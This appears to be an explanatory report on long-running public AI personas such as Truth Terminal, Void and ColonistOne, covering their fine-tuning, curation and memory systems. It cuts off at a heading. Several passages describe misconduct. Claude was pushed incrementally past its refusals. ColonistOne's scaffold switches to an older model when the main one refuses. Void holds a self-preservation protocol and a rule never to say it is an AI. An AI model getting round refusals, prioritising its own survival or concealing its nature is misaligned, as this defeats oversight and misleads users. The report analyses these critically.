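# Long-running public AI personas: how Truth Terminal and similar characters keep an identity over months

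## What a long-running public AI persona is

A persona is a character with a name and manner that a language model enacts, and a public persona acts under one name before an open audience over many sessions. Some public personas have run for months or years on social networks and streaming sites with the same aims, and a few involve money. The best known is Truth Terminal, an account on X (formerly Twitter) that Andy Ayrey, an AI researcher from New Zealand, runs on a model he adapted himself. Its first post, on 17 June 2024, read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths," according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*. By 8 July, according to the LessWrong post *Truth Terminal*, the account's posts had taken up what became their lasting theme, a mock religion around an old internet shock image.

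The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in Bitcoin that July, and an anonymous developer launched GOAT in October (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). GOAT is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency built around a joke or trend, whose price depends on attention. People sent some of the coins to Truth Terminal's wallet, and the holding passed a million dollars on 20 October, according to Lazar (2024) in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*.

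The account's steadiness needs explaining because the model behind it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what should come next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything particular to the present situation has to be in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. A session is one run of the model, from an empty context window until someone closes or clears it. At the start, the surrounding program usually inserts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions about the model's role, tools and rules. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, does change the weights.

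In this report, the operator is the person or team that runs the persona and can change or stop it. The scaffold consists of the programs, files, accounts, money and people around the model that keep the persona going.

A persona depends heavily on its scaffold even from one minute to the next. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith) describes the loop for a group of AI agents that have shared a chat room since 2025, each with its own computer. (An agent here is a language model that a program calls repeatedly so that it can act.) The program sends the model a prompt containing background and tool descriptions from the operators, notes the agent saved earlier, and a record of recent events. The model replies by picking one tool, such as a mouse click or a chat message. The program carries out the action, takes a screenshot, and sends a new prompt with the screenshot added. The record of recent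 events therefore grows with every step and eventually no longer fits in the prompt.

A long-running agent can fill its context window within days. The window is measured in tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. A hypothetical agent with a 200,000-token window that reads and writes 20,000 tokens a day (about 15,000 words), counting the posts it reads, its replies and its reasoning, would fill the window in 10 days. Over a year it would get through 7.3 million tokens, or more than thirty-six windows. If something from the first week still shapes its posts in month six, it must have been kept outside the window in the meantime.

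Saving notes helps, but the notes take up room in the window. Suppose the agent writes a 2,000-token note each time the window fills and loads all its notes at the start of the next session. Each session then has 2,000 fewer tokens to work with than the one before and runs a tenth of a day shorter. By the end of the year, 47 notes take up 94,000 tokens, almost half the window, and a session lasts little more than five days. The notes amount to about 1.3% of the text that went through the model. If no one shortens them, the agent eventually runs out of room to work. Either way, nearly everything that happened is lost unless it is stored elsewhere.

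### Five places where a persona can be stored

Ayrey himself has had trouble saying what the lasting thing is. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview, he wondered whether the agent was the model, or the ideas in it that other people picked up and spread, or the bot, whose output he steers by choosing among alternative continuations. It helps to ask where each part of the persona sits between sessions. There are five candidates:

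- The weights hold general knowledge, habits of speech and, if the operator has fine-tuned the model, much of the character.
- The operator's choices hold the persona's assigned purpose, the rules on what may go out, and the decision to keep it running.
- Files hold the identity file, a text saying who the persona is that the program loads at the start of each session, and self-written notes, text the model saves in one session and reads in a later one.
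- The public account and its audience hold the name, the record of past posts, and what other people have come to expect of the character.
- Money and its legal owner hold the means to pay for computing and the claim on whatever the persona earns.

Personas can share some of these and still be distinct. For four months the AI Village ran a second agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its existing one. The two had the same weights but different scaffolds and separate histories. Binksmith reports no major difference in competence between them.

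Separate personas can also run the same code. Void is an agent on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Its operator, Cameron Pfiffer, has published the program that runs it, and anyone can copy it. But the setup instructions in the repository, *void*, require a new memory account and a new Bluesky handle, so the copy runs as a separate bot.

Void has also generated conflicting texts about what it is. *Void* (2025), dated 26 June, refers to "the source code that constitutes my being". A blog post, *Technical Analysis of the Void Entity*, places the identity in stored memory: "The model is the engine, but the memory is the self." Neither sentence is much evidence, since a model can describe itself fluently either way, whichever account is true. The way Pfiffer built the system is better evidence, and it favours the memory account for Void, whose personality is stored in an editable block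 of text that is always in the context window. Ayrey fine-tuned Truth Terminal's model, by contrast, so a good part of that character is in the weights and would survive the loss of every memory file.

Readers can easily underrate the operator's role because the posts appear under the persona's name. Lazar reports that Ayrey filters out racist posts and selects which posts Truth Terminal replies to, and that the account can use its money only through him. In the AI Village, the operators usually set a new goal every Monday and send one to four steering messages during the rest of the week. The goals last a week because the operators put a reminder of them in the system prompt.

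Someone also has to pay to keep a persona running. Binksmith says the Village costs around $10,000 a month, which a charity covers. ColonistOne, an agent that the English software developer Jack Parnell set up to market a social network for AI agents, costs him $80 to $100 a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*. Dodge reports in *Slop World* that Ayrey set up a foundation for Truth Terminal in January 2025, through which human custodians can enter into contracts on its behalf.

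Anything not stored in one of the five places is lost, and ColonistOne is an example. Between 1 June and 3 September 2026 it sent 2,150 emails, mostly to researchers, asking each whether it had merely rediscovered a known result in their field, and then it stopped. When Hindustan Times asked why, the agent wrote that its notes contained no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell, and that the scaffold had already deleted that week's session logs, as it does 30 days after a session ends. This answer is model output, and the newspaper did not check it against the files. If the answer is right, no one can now recover the reason the emails stopped.

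A carrier can also survive without having any effect. Binksmith mentions that a Village agent sometimes leaves its Twitter account out of its notes and never posts there again. The account still exists, with its name and followers, but no later session has text pointing to it.

### What sets a public persona apart

An ordinary chatbot, such as ChatGPT in its default form, also plays a character, the helpful assistant. It does so in a very large number of separate private conversations, and no single public record builds up under one name. Some chatbots now store facts about the user, but these don't give the assistant a public history of its own.

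Companion bots come closer, since they play a friend or partner with a fixed name and manner and may do so for years. But each copy talks to only one user and develops separately, so the public has no shared character to watch, quote or hold to its earlier statements.

By contrast, scripted social-media bots act in the open under one name, sometimes for a very long time, but their behaviour comes from fixed rules. Lazar describes swarms of accounts on X that spot popular memes and advertise new coins named after them. A bot can do that job without a language model, and it stays consistent because the same program does the same thing every day.

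The definition also depends on duration. Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, had a name, a manner and a public audience, but the company shut it down within 16 hours of its release, after it began to produce racist posts.

Some cases are borderline. In September 2026 the streamer N3on announced what he called his last stream as a human being, to be replaced by a never-ending AI stream. Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*, reports that he responded to the backlash by telling viewers the stream was not AI. Even if it were AI, as first announced, it would borrow its name and character from a living man who still uses both, which makes it hard to say what the model and its scaffold contribute. The AI Village agents are borderline because their aims change almost weekly, and their continuity lies in their notes, accounts and public record.

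The definition also leaves open who holds a persona's recurring aims. Under the role-play interpretation, what a model says and does in character shows the character's goals, not the model's own.

### The main cases

This report returns often to five cases. They differ in almost every way that could affect continuity: who chose the persona's purpose, how much of the persona is stored in files, and whether the operator altered the model.

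| Name | Start | Model | Operator | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-sama | December 2022, in its present form | A large language model with a synthetic voice | Vedal (pseudonym) | Twitch, Bilibili, YouTube |
| Truth Terminal | 17 June 2024 | Llama 70B, fine-tuned | Andy Ayrey | X |
| AI Village agents | 1 April 2025 | A different commercial or open model for nearly every agent | The charity behind the AI Digest website | Their own computers, a shared chat, the web, email |
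| Void | By 26 June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro at that date | Cameron Pfiffer | Bluesky, X |
| ColonistOne | 1 February 2026 | Claude Opus | Jack Parnell | The Colony, GitHub, email |

Neuro-sama is a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated avatar. Fanpage.it's *La streamer con più abbonamenti su Twich non è mai esistitia* traces it to a 2019 bot that played the rhythm game osu!, and dates its relaunch as a talking character to December 2022. The later date matters here because the early bot had no speech. Its audience is by far the largest of the five. In January 2026, The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* reported that it had 296,482 active paying subscribers, against 76,028 for the leading human streamer. Both articles describe the model only as a large language model, so they don't show how often Vedal has replaced it.

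Sources disagree about when Truth Terminal's X account opened and which model Truth Terminal ran on. Dodge says Ayrey opened the account in July 2024, but its first post is dated June. The LessWrong post *Truth Terminal* names the model as Llama 3.1 70B, while Lazar and CIP say only Llama 70B. Meta released Llama 3.1 in late July 2024, about five weeks after the account's first post. Ayrey may have switched to it later, but it can't have been the public model he started with.

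The AI Village began with four agents and has grown to more than fifteen, which run for four hours every weekday. Its operators add new models as the leading companies release them and rarely remove old ones. An agent usually leaves only when the company that made its model shuts it down.

The table's date for Void comes from a self-description that describes it as already active on Bluesky, so Void started earlier. The sample settings in its repository name a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but that is the default for people building their own bots from the code and isn't evidence of what Void runs on.

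ColonistOne's start date is the day its account on The Colony opened. That date, like most of the figures about it, comes from the agent's own emailed answers. The agent also qualified its entry in the model column, saying that when the main model refuses a request, the system can switch to an older one without notice. By ColonistOne's count, the older model handled about 4% of the logged steps between late July and late September 2026.

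## How Truth Terminal was trained and how its posts are chosen

Truth Terminal's character goes back to conversations that Andy Ayrey held or set up with Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in March 2024. Burt Helm of The Information describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, and the experiments as a passion project. Most public information about how the bot was built comes from Ayrey's own posts and interviews. The accounts agree on the outline but disagree on several details, including what he trained the model on.

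### The Infinite Backrooms

At first Ayrey talked to Opus himself, through Anthropic's developer interface. According to Dodge, he would bring up sex, consciousness or disappearing into a void, which Opus was less likely to refuse to discuss than drug recipes, and push a little further with each message. The replies grew stranger as he went. To free his evenings, he then automated the exchange with a script that connected two instances of Opus, so that each one's output became the other's next input. On 19 March 2024, according to the LessWrong post *Truth Terminal*, he opened Infinite Backrooms, a website where the conversations ran continuously.

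One instance had a prompt full of talk about self-awareness. The other had a prompt, popular among AI hobbyists at the time, that made it imitate a command line, a text-only screen where a user types commands and the computer prints results. The script also told both instances that they were in a safe environment, gave them Ctrl+C (the key combination that stops a running program) as a safeword, and promised that Ayrey would step in if things got dangerous, though he never did. The LessWrong post attributes some of the strangeness to this promise, which is plausible, but it reports no comparison with a script without the promise.

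According to a correction at the end of the post, Ayrey only prompted Opus for the purpose, partly with the help of other copies of Claude. The main text also says that he fine-tuned it, which the correction withdraws. So the Backrooms conversations came from Opus with Anthropic's original weights and some long, peculiar prompts.

Conversations like these tend to reinforce their early themes, because each turn is added to the input. A theme that comes up early stays in both instances' input and makes related text more probable. In an ordinary chat, the human keeps adding new requests and corrections, but these conversations had no outside input. Ayrey told Dodge that in about a third of some 9,000 conversations, the two instances arrived at ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Sometimes they acted out dissolving into the void or finished each other's sentences.

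*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) offers some outside support for this. It analyses two long conversations that Shanahan had with Opus in the same month. For the second, on 20 March, he adapted WorldSim, a prompt by Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research that has the model act as the command line of an imaginary, all-powerful computer. Within a few exchanges Opus was writing Buddhist prophecy. Ayrey's command-line prompt was probably WorldSim or a related prompt.

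However, Shanahan had called on Maitreya, the future Buddha, just before, and Ayrey had primed one of his two instances with talk of consciousness, so we can't tell from either case what Opus would write about without priming. Shanahan and Singler also traced the imagery to sacred texts, science fiction and online subcultures, and judged that much of it remixed what people had been writing for decades.

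### The Goatse religion and the paper about it

Goatse was a shock website that showed a man stretching his anus, and pranksters tricked each other into opening it. In one Backrooms conversation the two instances wrote the "Goatse Gospels", which claimed that anyone who looks at the picture with understanding gains insight into the nature of existence. The verses, such as "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane", mix biblical and Eastern formulas with the image.

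Ayrey told Dodge he saw at once that this was "quite a sticky meme". He wrote a paper about it with another instance of Claude that had taken no part in the Backrooms. The paper, titled *The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism* according to Lazar, uses "LLMtheism" to mean a religion that comes out of language models, and the Goatse Gospel is its case study.

Opus could not have retained the religion, because its weights stayed the same and the next pair of instances started without the gospel. The religion survived because the website kept the transcript and Ayrey liked it. It was also a very rare output. According to the LessWrong post, Ayrey picked out several Goatse conversations, but even thirty would be only a third of one percent of the 9,000 conversations. So Ayrey had already chosen the theme from thousands of conversations before fine-tuning began.

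### What Ayrey trained the model on

Ayrey next thought of making a model that would write his side of the conversation, so that Claude could keep talking to a copy of him. Dodge dates both this idea and the opening of the X account to July, which is too late.

To fine-tune a model for this purpose, a program has it predict each next token in a passage, then adjusts its weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training is meant to reduce the average penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model initially gives "goatse" a probability of 0.001 after the words "contemplating the", for example, the penalty for that token is 6.9. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.7. Over many passages, these adjustments make the model generally write like the training text.

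How often a passage appears therefore matters a great deal, and Ayrey's code mistakenly used some passages more often than their share of the data. He told Dodge that it oversampled the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, such as a request for memes combining goatse with the Minions cartoon characters. In a made-up set of 10,000 exchanges, 500 (5%) might end in a refusal. If a bug repeats each of those 500 fifty times, they become 25,000 examples against 9,500 others, or 72% of the total.

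The mistake is consistent with how the model turned out. If the script trained it on Ayrey's side of the exchange, as the aim of copying him suggests, then every refused exchange taught it to write a provocation, with Claude's refusal only as context. Ayrey had wanted the model to copy his curious and reflective side. By his own account, it instead resembled the attention-seeking teenager he had been on forums in the early 2000s.

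He had given a somewhat different explanation the summer before. In Siwei Guai Guai (2024), *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, published on 20 July, Ayrey also blames oversampling, but of other material: explorations of mental concepts, references to the comic-book journalist Spider Jerusalem, and internet subcultures such as cryptography. Both explanations could be true of the same faulty script. The sources differ more sharply on the rest of the recipe:

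| Source | Date | Base for the fine-tuning | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siwei Guai Guai | July 2024 | llama3-70b-base | Ayrey's personal dialogue records and related data |
| Lazar | October 2024 | Llama 70b | Ayrey's conversations with Claude Opus |
| LessWrong post | After October 2024 | Llama 3.1-70b | About 500 Backrooms conversations and the Goatse paper |
| CIP | After October 2024 | Llama 70b | Conversations with Claude Opus, about 500 megabytes |
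| Dodge | March 2025 | Not named | Ayrey's own interactions, mostly those that met a refusal |

The figures of 500 megabytes and 500 conversations almost certainly don't describe the same data. The longer of Shanahan's two conversations, which he describes as a single exchange of 49 turns, was 43,000 words long. At about six bytes per English word, 500 conversations of that length would come to about 130 megabytes.

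The 500 megabytes also can't consist only of chats in which Ayrey took part. Opus had been out for 15 weeks when Truth Terminal first posted, and 83 million words in that time is close to 800,000 a day. If Ayrey's figure is right, the set must have included automated transcripts, repeated copies or a lot of other text. But he said "maybe" when he gave it, so the figure may be rough.

The LessWrong version also conflicts with what Ayrey told CIP. He said that when the bot was first switched on, it began speaking to him the way he speaks. But he doesn't speak in the Backrooms transcripts, and a model trained only on those and the paper ought to sound like two Claudes in a trance-like conversation. This suggests that his own chats were the main training data, though the Backrooms conversations and the paper may have been included as well.

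Siwei Guai Guai gives the starting model as "llama3-70b-base", which is consistent with Llama 3.1 having come out too late to be used. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to act as a polite assistant. In Dodge's example, a base model asked for help with homework might respond "I have to get it done tonight", as if another student were talking. If Ayrey started from a base model, he would have had little assistant-like behavior to train away, and the finished model would have had little of it to revert to.

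### What the weights could and couldn't carry

Voice is the easiest thing to pass on through fine-tuning, and hobbyists had done it before with personal text. Willison's *Replacing my best friends with an LLM* describes how Izzy Miller fine-tuned an early Llama model on 500,000 messages from a seven-year group chat with college friends, so that it could continue their conversation. In *I fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on my blog*, Nottingham fine-tuned a model of Truth Terminal's size on blog posts and liked the results, though this was an impression rather than a test result.

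Truth Terminal's voice is recognisable enough for others to copy. *ct agents*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pairs requests for a tweet "in the style of terminal of truths" with sample answers, a format suited to training another model to write in the same voice. In one sample, the speaker calls itself an imitation of "andy ayrey, a randy austrlian entrepreneur", but Ayrey is from New Zealand. Whether or not the account ever posted this, the mistake is typical, because fine-tuning preserves style much better than facts.

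A model fine-tuned on another model's text can pick up that model's tastes, sometimes even when the text shows no sign of them. Willison summarises a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Subliminal Learning*, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on lists of numbers generated by another model that loved owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model answered "owl", whereas before fine-tuning it had answered "dolphin". It isn't clear that this hidden transfer works between models as different as Claude and Llama. It isn't needed to explain Truth Terminal's interest in goatse, because the training text mentioned goatse explicitly.

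The obsession nevertheless took three weeks to appear on X, according to the timeline in the LessWrong post. From 17 June to 4 July the account posted jokes and general musings. On 5 July it announced that the bot was switching its main source of news from X to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, though nobody has confirmed that the bot had any access to 4chan. The first posts about goats and excrement came late that evening. Just after midnight on 8 July, a user's question to the bot included the phrase "deep shitposts". The bot's reply three hours later mentioned goatse, and the theme persisted from then on.

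The LessWrong post compares this to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The comparison seems too strong, because researchers who study sleeper agents train the trigger in deliberately, and nobody did so here. Ayrey also told Dodge he remembers the model being fond of the Goatse Gospels from the moment he turned it on, and X shows only the posts he let through. The three quiet weeks may be due as much to his choices, or to the subjects users happened to raise, as to anything dormant in the weights.

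Know Your Meme instead traces the obsession with goatse to a "Claude Backrooms" server, which the bot joined with two Claude chatbots that had imagined the religion. The LessWrong post also places Truth Terminal on a Discord server with other chatbots before it joined X. Text from a chat server could have started the bot talking about goatse, but without saved notes the effect would have ended with the session. Training better explains why the theme lasted for months.

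The weights of a model that Ayrey trained by June 2024 contain nothing about Andreessen's grant in July or the GOAT coin in October. The bot could still write about both, because other people's messages put them into its context window. On 9 July it posted that it wanted to buy Andreessen. When he reminded it of this while it was asking him for money, it replied that buying him would be wrong after all. Two days later it told Ayrey that it wanted a yacht, and when he answered that $50,000 wouldn't buy one, it asked about cheaper yachts. The bot needed only the text in its context window to write each of these replies, even though together they can look like a continuing train of thought.

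### From draft to post

A program called World Interface connects the model to X. It gives the model a simulated command line, much like the one in the Backrooms, and one of the available commands is for posting to X. To post, the model writes the command followed by the text of the post, and it can add the address of an image. The program reads the command and passes it on.

The LessWrong post reproduces part of one prompt, including a warning in capitals that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and must remember to go back to Twitter. The model's next post describes a dream about being a machine learning model "stuck in a loop" and ends with relief at being human. It looks like a riff on the warning, which Ayrey had added to keep the program running, but followers saw only the post and would have taken it for a bot brooding on its condition. The line about being human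 also makes sense for a model that had learned to write a man's side of a conversation.

According to Lazar, the model receives a restricted stream of other people's posts on X, including some replies and direct messages. Ayrey also picks which posts it answers, so he influences both what enters its context window and what it posts.

In between, he chooses among drafts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws from these at random, so the same prompt can give a different text each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the texts differ. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With two candidate words at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 75% and 25%, so the unlikely word comes up more often and the drafts vary more.

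To choose among continuations, Ayrey generates several from the same point, keeps the most interesting one, and generates several more from there. He described this to CIP as working his way into "branches of novelty". With five options at each of ten points, he could reach any of nearly ten million possible texts without writing any of the text himself.

Finally, Ayrey decides what to publish. Siwei Guai Guai reported in July 2024 that the model writes all the posts and that the developer reviews them and publishes a selection. Lazar's October account describes slightly looser control, with the bot allowed to post anything that passes the racism filter, including sexual content. The LessWrong post calls the posting autonomous. These accounts are consistent if "autonomous" means only that the model writes the posts. All of the bot's posts, like its money, go through Ayrey.

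The clearest statement that Ayrey reviews every post dates from that first summer, and he may have relaxed this later. He was still blocking some posts in early 2025, when he told Dodge that "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" was a reason for bringing in a specialist in childhood trauma.

His control was also incomplete. After the GOAT coin took off, crypto promoters wrote to the bot constantly, and it once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey later built a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto accounts. Dodge doesn't specify whether the filter removes messages before the model reads them, which would change what it writes about, or removes drafts afterward, which would change only what the public reads.

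### How choosing among drafts steers a persona

Suppose 15% of the model's drafts mention goatse (the numbers here are invented). If Ayrey published the first draft every time, 15% of posts would mention it. Suppose instead that he looks at five drafts and picks one that mentions goatse whenever he can. The chance that all five lack it is 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so about 56% of posts would mention it. In both cases, the weights are the same and the model wrote every word.

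Posts also influence later posts if the model can see its recent ones or the replies to them. Suppose the share of goatse drafts is 30% after a goatse post and 15% after any other post. If each post comes from a single draft, the long-run share *s* of goatse posts satisfies *s* = 0.30*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 18%. If there are five drafts to choose from and a goatse draft is always posted when there is one, the chances of a goatse post rise to 83% and 56%, and *s* rises to about 77%.

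| | First draft published | Goatse draft picked from five |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier posts have no effect | 15% | 56% |
| A goatse post doubles the chance in the next drafts | 18% | 77% |

Feedback from earlier posts adds three percentage points on its own and more than twenty when combined with selection. An operator who finds one kind of joke slightly funnier than the others could turn an occasional theme into the persona's whole public identity, possibly without noticing.

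Selection also hides the model's worst drafts. If 2% of drafts were racist and the account posted ten times a day, an unfiltered feed would include about six racist posts a month. A reviewer who caught 19 out of 20 would cut that to roughly one every three months. Followers would see a rude but mostly harmless character and couldn't tell how often the model wrote something worse.

How far any of this applies to Truth Terminal depends on how many drafts Ayrey generates and what the rejected ones contain, and neither is public. Ayrey says he prefers novelty, which should count against a theme that has already come up many times. Yet the account kept posting about goatse for months, and Lazar, who had followed it from the start, was growing bored with it by October. If Ayrey was selecting for novelty and the theme still dominated, it must have been very common in the drafts. That suggests the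 theme persisted mainly through the model's weights, though this relies on Ayrey's description of his own taste and can't be checked without the discarded drafts.

### Memory, and changes since 2024

It is not reliably known whether Truth Terminal has any stored memory. Descriptions of how it works don't mention self-written notes or a searchable database, but this is only weak evidence that it has neither, since the descriptions are short and mostly written for readers interested in crypto. The behaviour they report doesn't require such a memory. The voice and the obsession would come from the weights, and its knowledge of recent events from the stream of posts and messages. An accurate, unprompted reference to something private from weeks earlier, which nobody had since mentioned to the bot, would be better evidence of memory. Only Ayrey can check for this, because nobody else sees the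 full input.

The weights may also have changed since June 2024. In its exchange with Andreessen, the bot proposed spending $10,000 to $15,000 on improving its model. By March 2025, Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, was working on training to give AI models, including Truth Terminal, what he calls pro-social values. Dodge reports that in the lab's forum, where the bot talked with people interested in AI consciousness and child development, it had become "sweet" and repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money. New training could have caused this, but so could gentler conversation partners, since a model's replies depend heavily on the messages it gets. Ayrey hasn't given dates or version numbers that would help distinguish these explanations.

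There is little evidence for 2026. The Grid's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in a registry of crypto projects, listed the bot in July as live and "semi-autonomous". It also listed Loria, a framework still in development that is meant to run Truth Terminal and a second version of the Infinite Backrooms. Loria is also meant to let people and AI agents build up shared context. If Ayrey finishes it, Loria might give the bot the kind of stored record it seems to lack. The entry describes no posts from 2026, and its dates are unreliable. It dates the project's start to 1 December 2023, three months before Anthropic released the model whose conversations led to Truth Terminal.

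## Identity files and self-written notes

Ayrey fine-tuned Truth Terminal's model himself, so he could put much of the character into the weights. Void, ColonistOne and most of the AI Village agents run on commercial models that other customers also use, so whatever sets these personas apart has to reach the model as text, at the start of a session or during it.

### The note-keeping cycle

Systems differ in the details, but most go through the same five steps:

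1. The program starts a session and loads the identity file into the context window, usually as part of the system prompt.
2. The program or the model fetches older notes that seem relevant, such as notes about the person who has just sent a message.
3. The model acts. It writes a post, answers a message or uses a tool, and each action adds text to the window.
4. The model saves notes, either when it chooses to or when the program prompts it, for example because the window is nearly full.
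5. When the window is full, the program drops the older text or replaces it with a summary that a model writes. The next session starts again at step 1.

In step 4 the model has to choose what to save without knowing what a later session will need. Summaries have the same problem, because a detail that looks trivial when the program shortens the text can matter later (Menon, 2026, *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*). Menon says that users of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, describe the agent's forgetting as sudden rather than gradual. The agent works well until the program summarises the conversation, then asks about something it has just discussed with the user.

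Losses also compound, because each summary becomes part of the text that the next one shortens. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving any one summary, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten and about a 2% chance of surviving 36, which is about a year's worth for the hypothetical agent with a 200,000-token window. The identity file avoids these losses because the program loads the same words every time. A persona can therefore keep its name and manner for a year while losing nearly all record of why it took up a particular project. Some systems let the model rewrite the identity file, which removes this protection.

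### Two designs from 2023

Many current systems follow one of two papers from 2023. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, describes 25 characters in a simulated small town. The program writes down everything a character perceives as a list of short sentences with time stamps. Since the list soon outgrows the context window, the program scores every entry before the character acts and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

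score = recency + importance + relevance

The general formula gives each term a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program rescales each term to between 0 and 1.

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the entry. It falls to half after about 138 hours, a little under six days, and to less than 3% after thirty days.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program saves the entry. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
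- Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation. The program turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them.

The program measures a memory's recency from the last time it retrieved that memory, not from the date of the event. If followers keep asking a persona about the same subject, its notes on that subject stay near the top of the list, and the persona keeps returning to it even though its identity file has not changed.

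Park and colleagues also had the characters draw general conclusions, which they call reflections. When the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the program showed the model the 100 latest entries and asked what questions those entries could answer. This happened two or three times a day. The program then retrieved entries for each question and asked the model for general insights, with the numbers of the entries that supported them. One character, Klaus Mueller, got the note that he was dedicated to his research on gentrification this way. Reflections went into the same list as the raw events, and later reflections could build on them. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use the 2023 scoring scheme.

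In the other design, *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), the model manages its own memory. The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small working memory and its much larger disk. The context window has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block that the model can rewrite, and a queue of recent messages. The block holds key facts about the user and the persona the model is playing. Outside the window, one database stores every past message and another stores longer texts that the model saves. Text in either database affects the model only after a search brings it back into the window.

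When the prompt fills about 70% of the context window, MemGPT inserts a warning so the model can save what it needs. When the window is full, MemGPT removes a large batch of old messages, for example half a window's worth, and writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in the database in full.

Packer and colleagues tested recall with chats in which two people had each played a fixed character over five sessions. They asked questions that only someone who remembered the chats could answer. GPT-4 got 32.1% right when it had a summary of the earlier sessions and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. But each question referred openly to an earlier conversation, which gave the model a reason to search. Followers of a public persona often don't mention earlier conversations, and if the context window contains no trace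 of an old promise, nothing prompts the model to look for it.

### Void's memory

Void runs on Letta, software developed from MemGPT. According to the void repository, Void's context window always contains three blocks of text: one for its personality, one called "zeitgeist" for the current mood on the network, and one for general knowledge about the people it meets.

When someone mentions Void or replies to it, the program collects the names of everyone in the thread and attaches a separate block of notes for each person. A newcomer's block contains only a placeholder. The model reads the thread and the blocks, can search its archive, replies, and can add to its notes on any participant. Then the program detaches the blocks. According to *Void's Memory System Analysis*, a document in the repository of another Bluesky bot called Phi, each block is limited to 5,000 characters and nothing shortens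 a full block automatically. A thread with twenty participants whose blocks were all full would add 100,000 characters, or more than 20,000 tokens.

The program also periodically runs Void without a message to answer, so that Void can review recent events and update its notes. For these sessions, the program attaches daily, monthly and yearly journals, then detaches them afterwards. The journals can therefore affect Void's replies only through what Void copies into the blocks that stay attached or finds by searching.

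The program can back up the whole agent to the public repository, so outsiders can read its notes. One backup, in a revision called *Update void*, has entries up to 7 August 2025. The stored messages were numbered up to about 33,200, and seven of them were in the context window. Anything else Void remembered at that moment had to come from a block or a search.

The backup has a block of rules, called protocols, that was almost 88% full. Many of the rules are housekeeping, such as a limit of three replies to a suspected bot. Others concern character. After Void ended a conversation too aggressively, Pfiffer had it add a rule to break off unproductive conversations calmly and give a reason. Another of his rules is to avoid empty conversations with other AIs, especially ones heading for what the entry calls a "spiritual bliss attractor", the sort of exchange Ayrey's two copies of Claude often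 fell into. Pfiffer made these changes without any training. Void saved his remarks as notes, which were in its context window for every later conversation.

Void's basic directive leaves a lot of room for such notes. In the June 2025 self-description, Void says its single directive is "to exist" and calls this a state to maintain, not a goal to achieve, which doesn't settle what to post on a given day. The more specific aims come from the protocols and from Pfiffer, who labelled Void a social scientist. One protocol gives priority to self-preservation in zero-sum situations, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It could have grown out of the directive, but the entry has no source or date. Void can do little to act on this protocol, because Pfiffer holds the accounts and can stop the program.

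In the blog post, Void says its periodic reviews confirmed that its memory is its self, but this confirmation is probably in part a paraphrase of its prompt. The standing instructions in the backup describe the ability to edit long-term memory as "a key part of what makes you a sentient being". The passage reads like stock text that comes with the framework, so it was probably in Void's context window when it wrote the post.

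However, a persona doesn't always follow the text loaded into it. Under the same instructions, Void must never say that it is an AI, yet it publicly describes itself as a digital entity and names the model it runs on. Its profile and other notes all present it as a digital being, and they evidently influenced it more than that one line did.

Pfiffer later moved the agent from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. In *Void 2*, a post about the change, the agent describes several copies of itself that run in parallel and share core memory and persona but handle different conversations. If memory is what makes Void the same agent, then Void survived the change of model and all the copies are Void. The agent still calls itself Void 2. Comparing its posts from before and after the change would be a fair test of how much of the character came from the notes.

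A controlled experiment gives good evidence that notes alone can carry a skill from one session to the next. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, put 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with blocks to stack and hills to climb, and gave them no task. Every hour the program cleared the context window and kept only the agent's files. After 30 hours the researchers compared these agents with 13 others that used the same model but had empty notes. When asked to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the new ones 3.5. The researchers then deleted every mention of one technique from one agent's files. The average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its scores on three other tasks didn't change. A voice or a set of tastes may depend more on the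 model than a skill does.

### What a SOUL.md file contains

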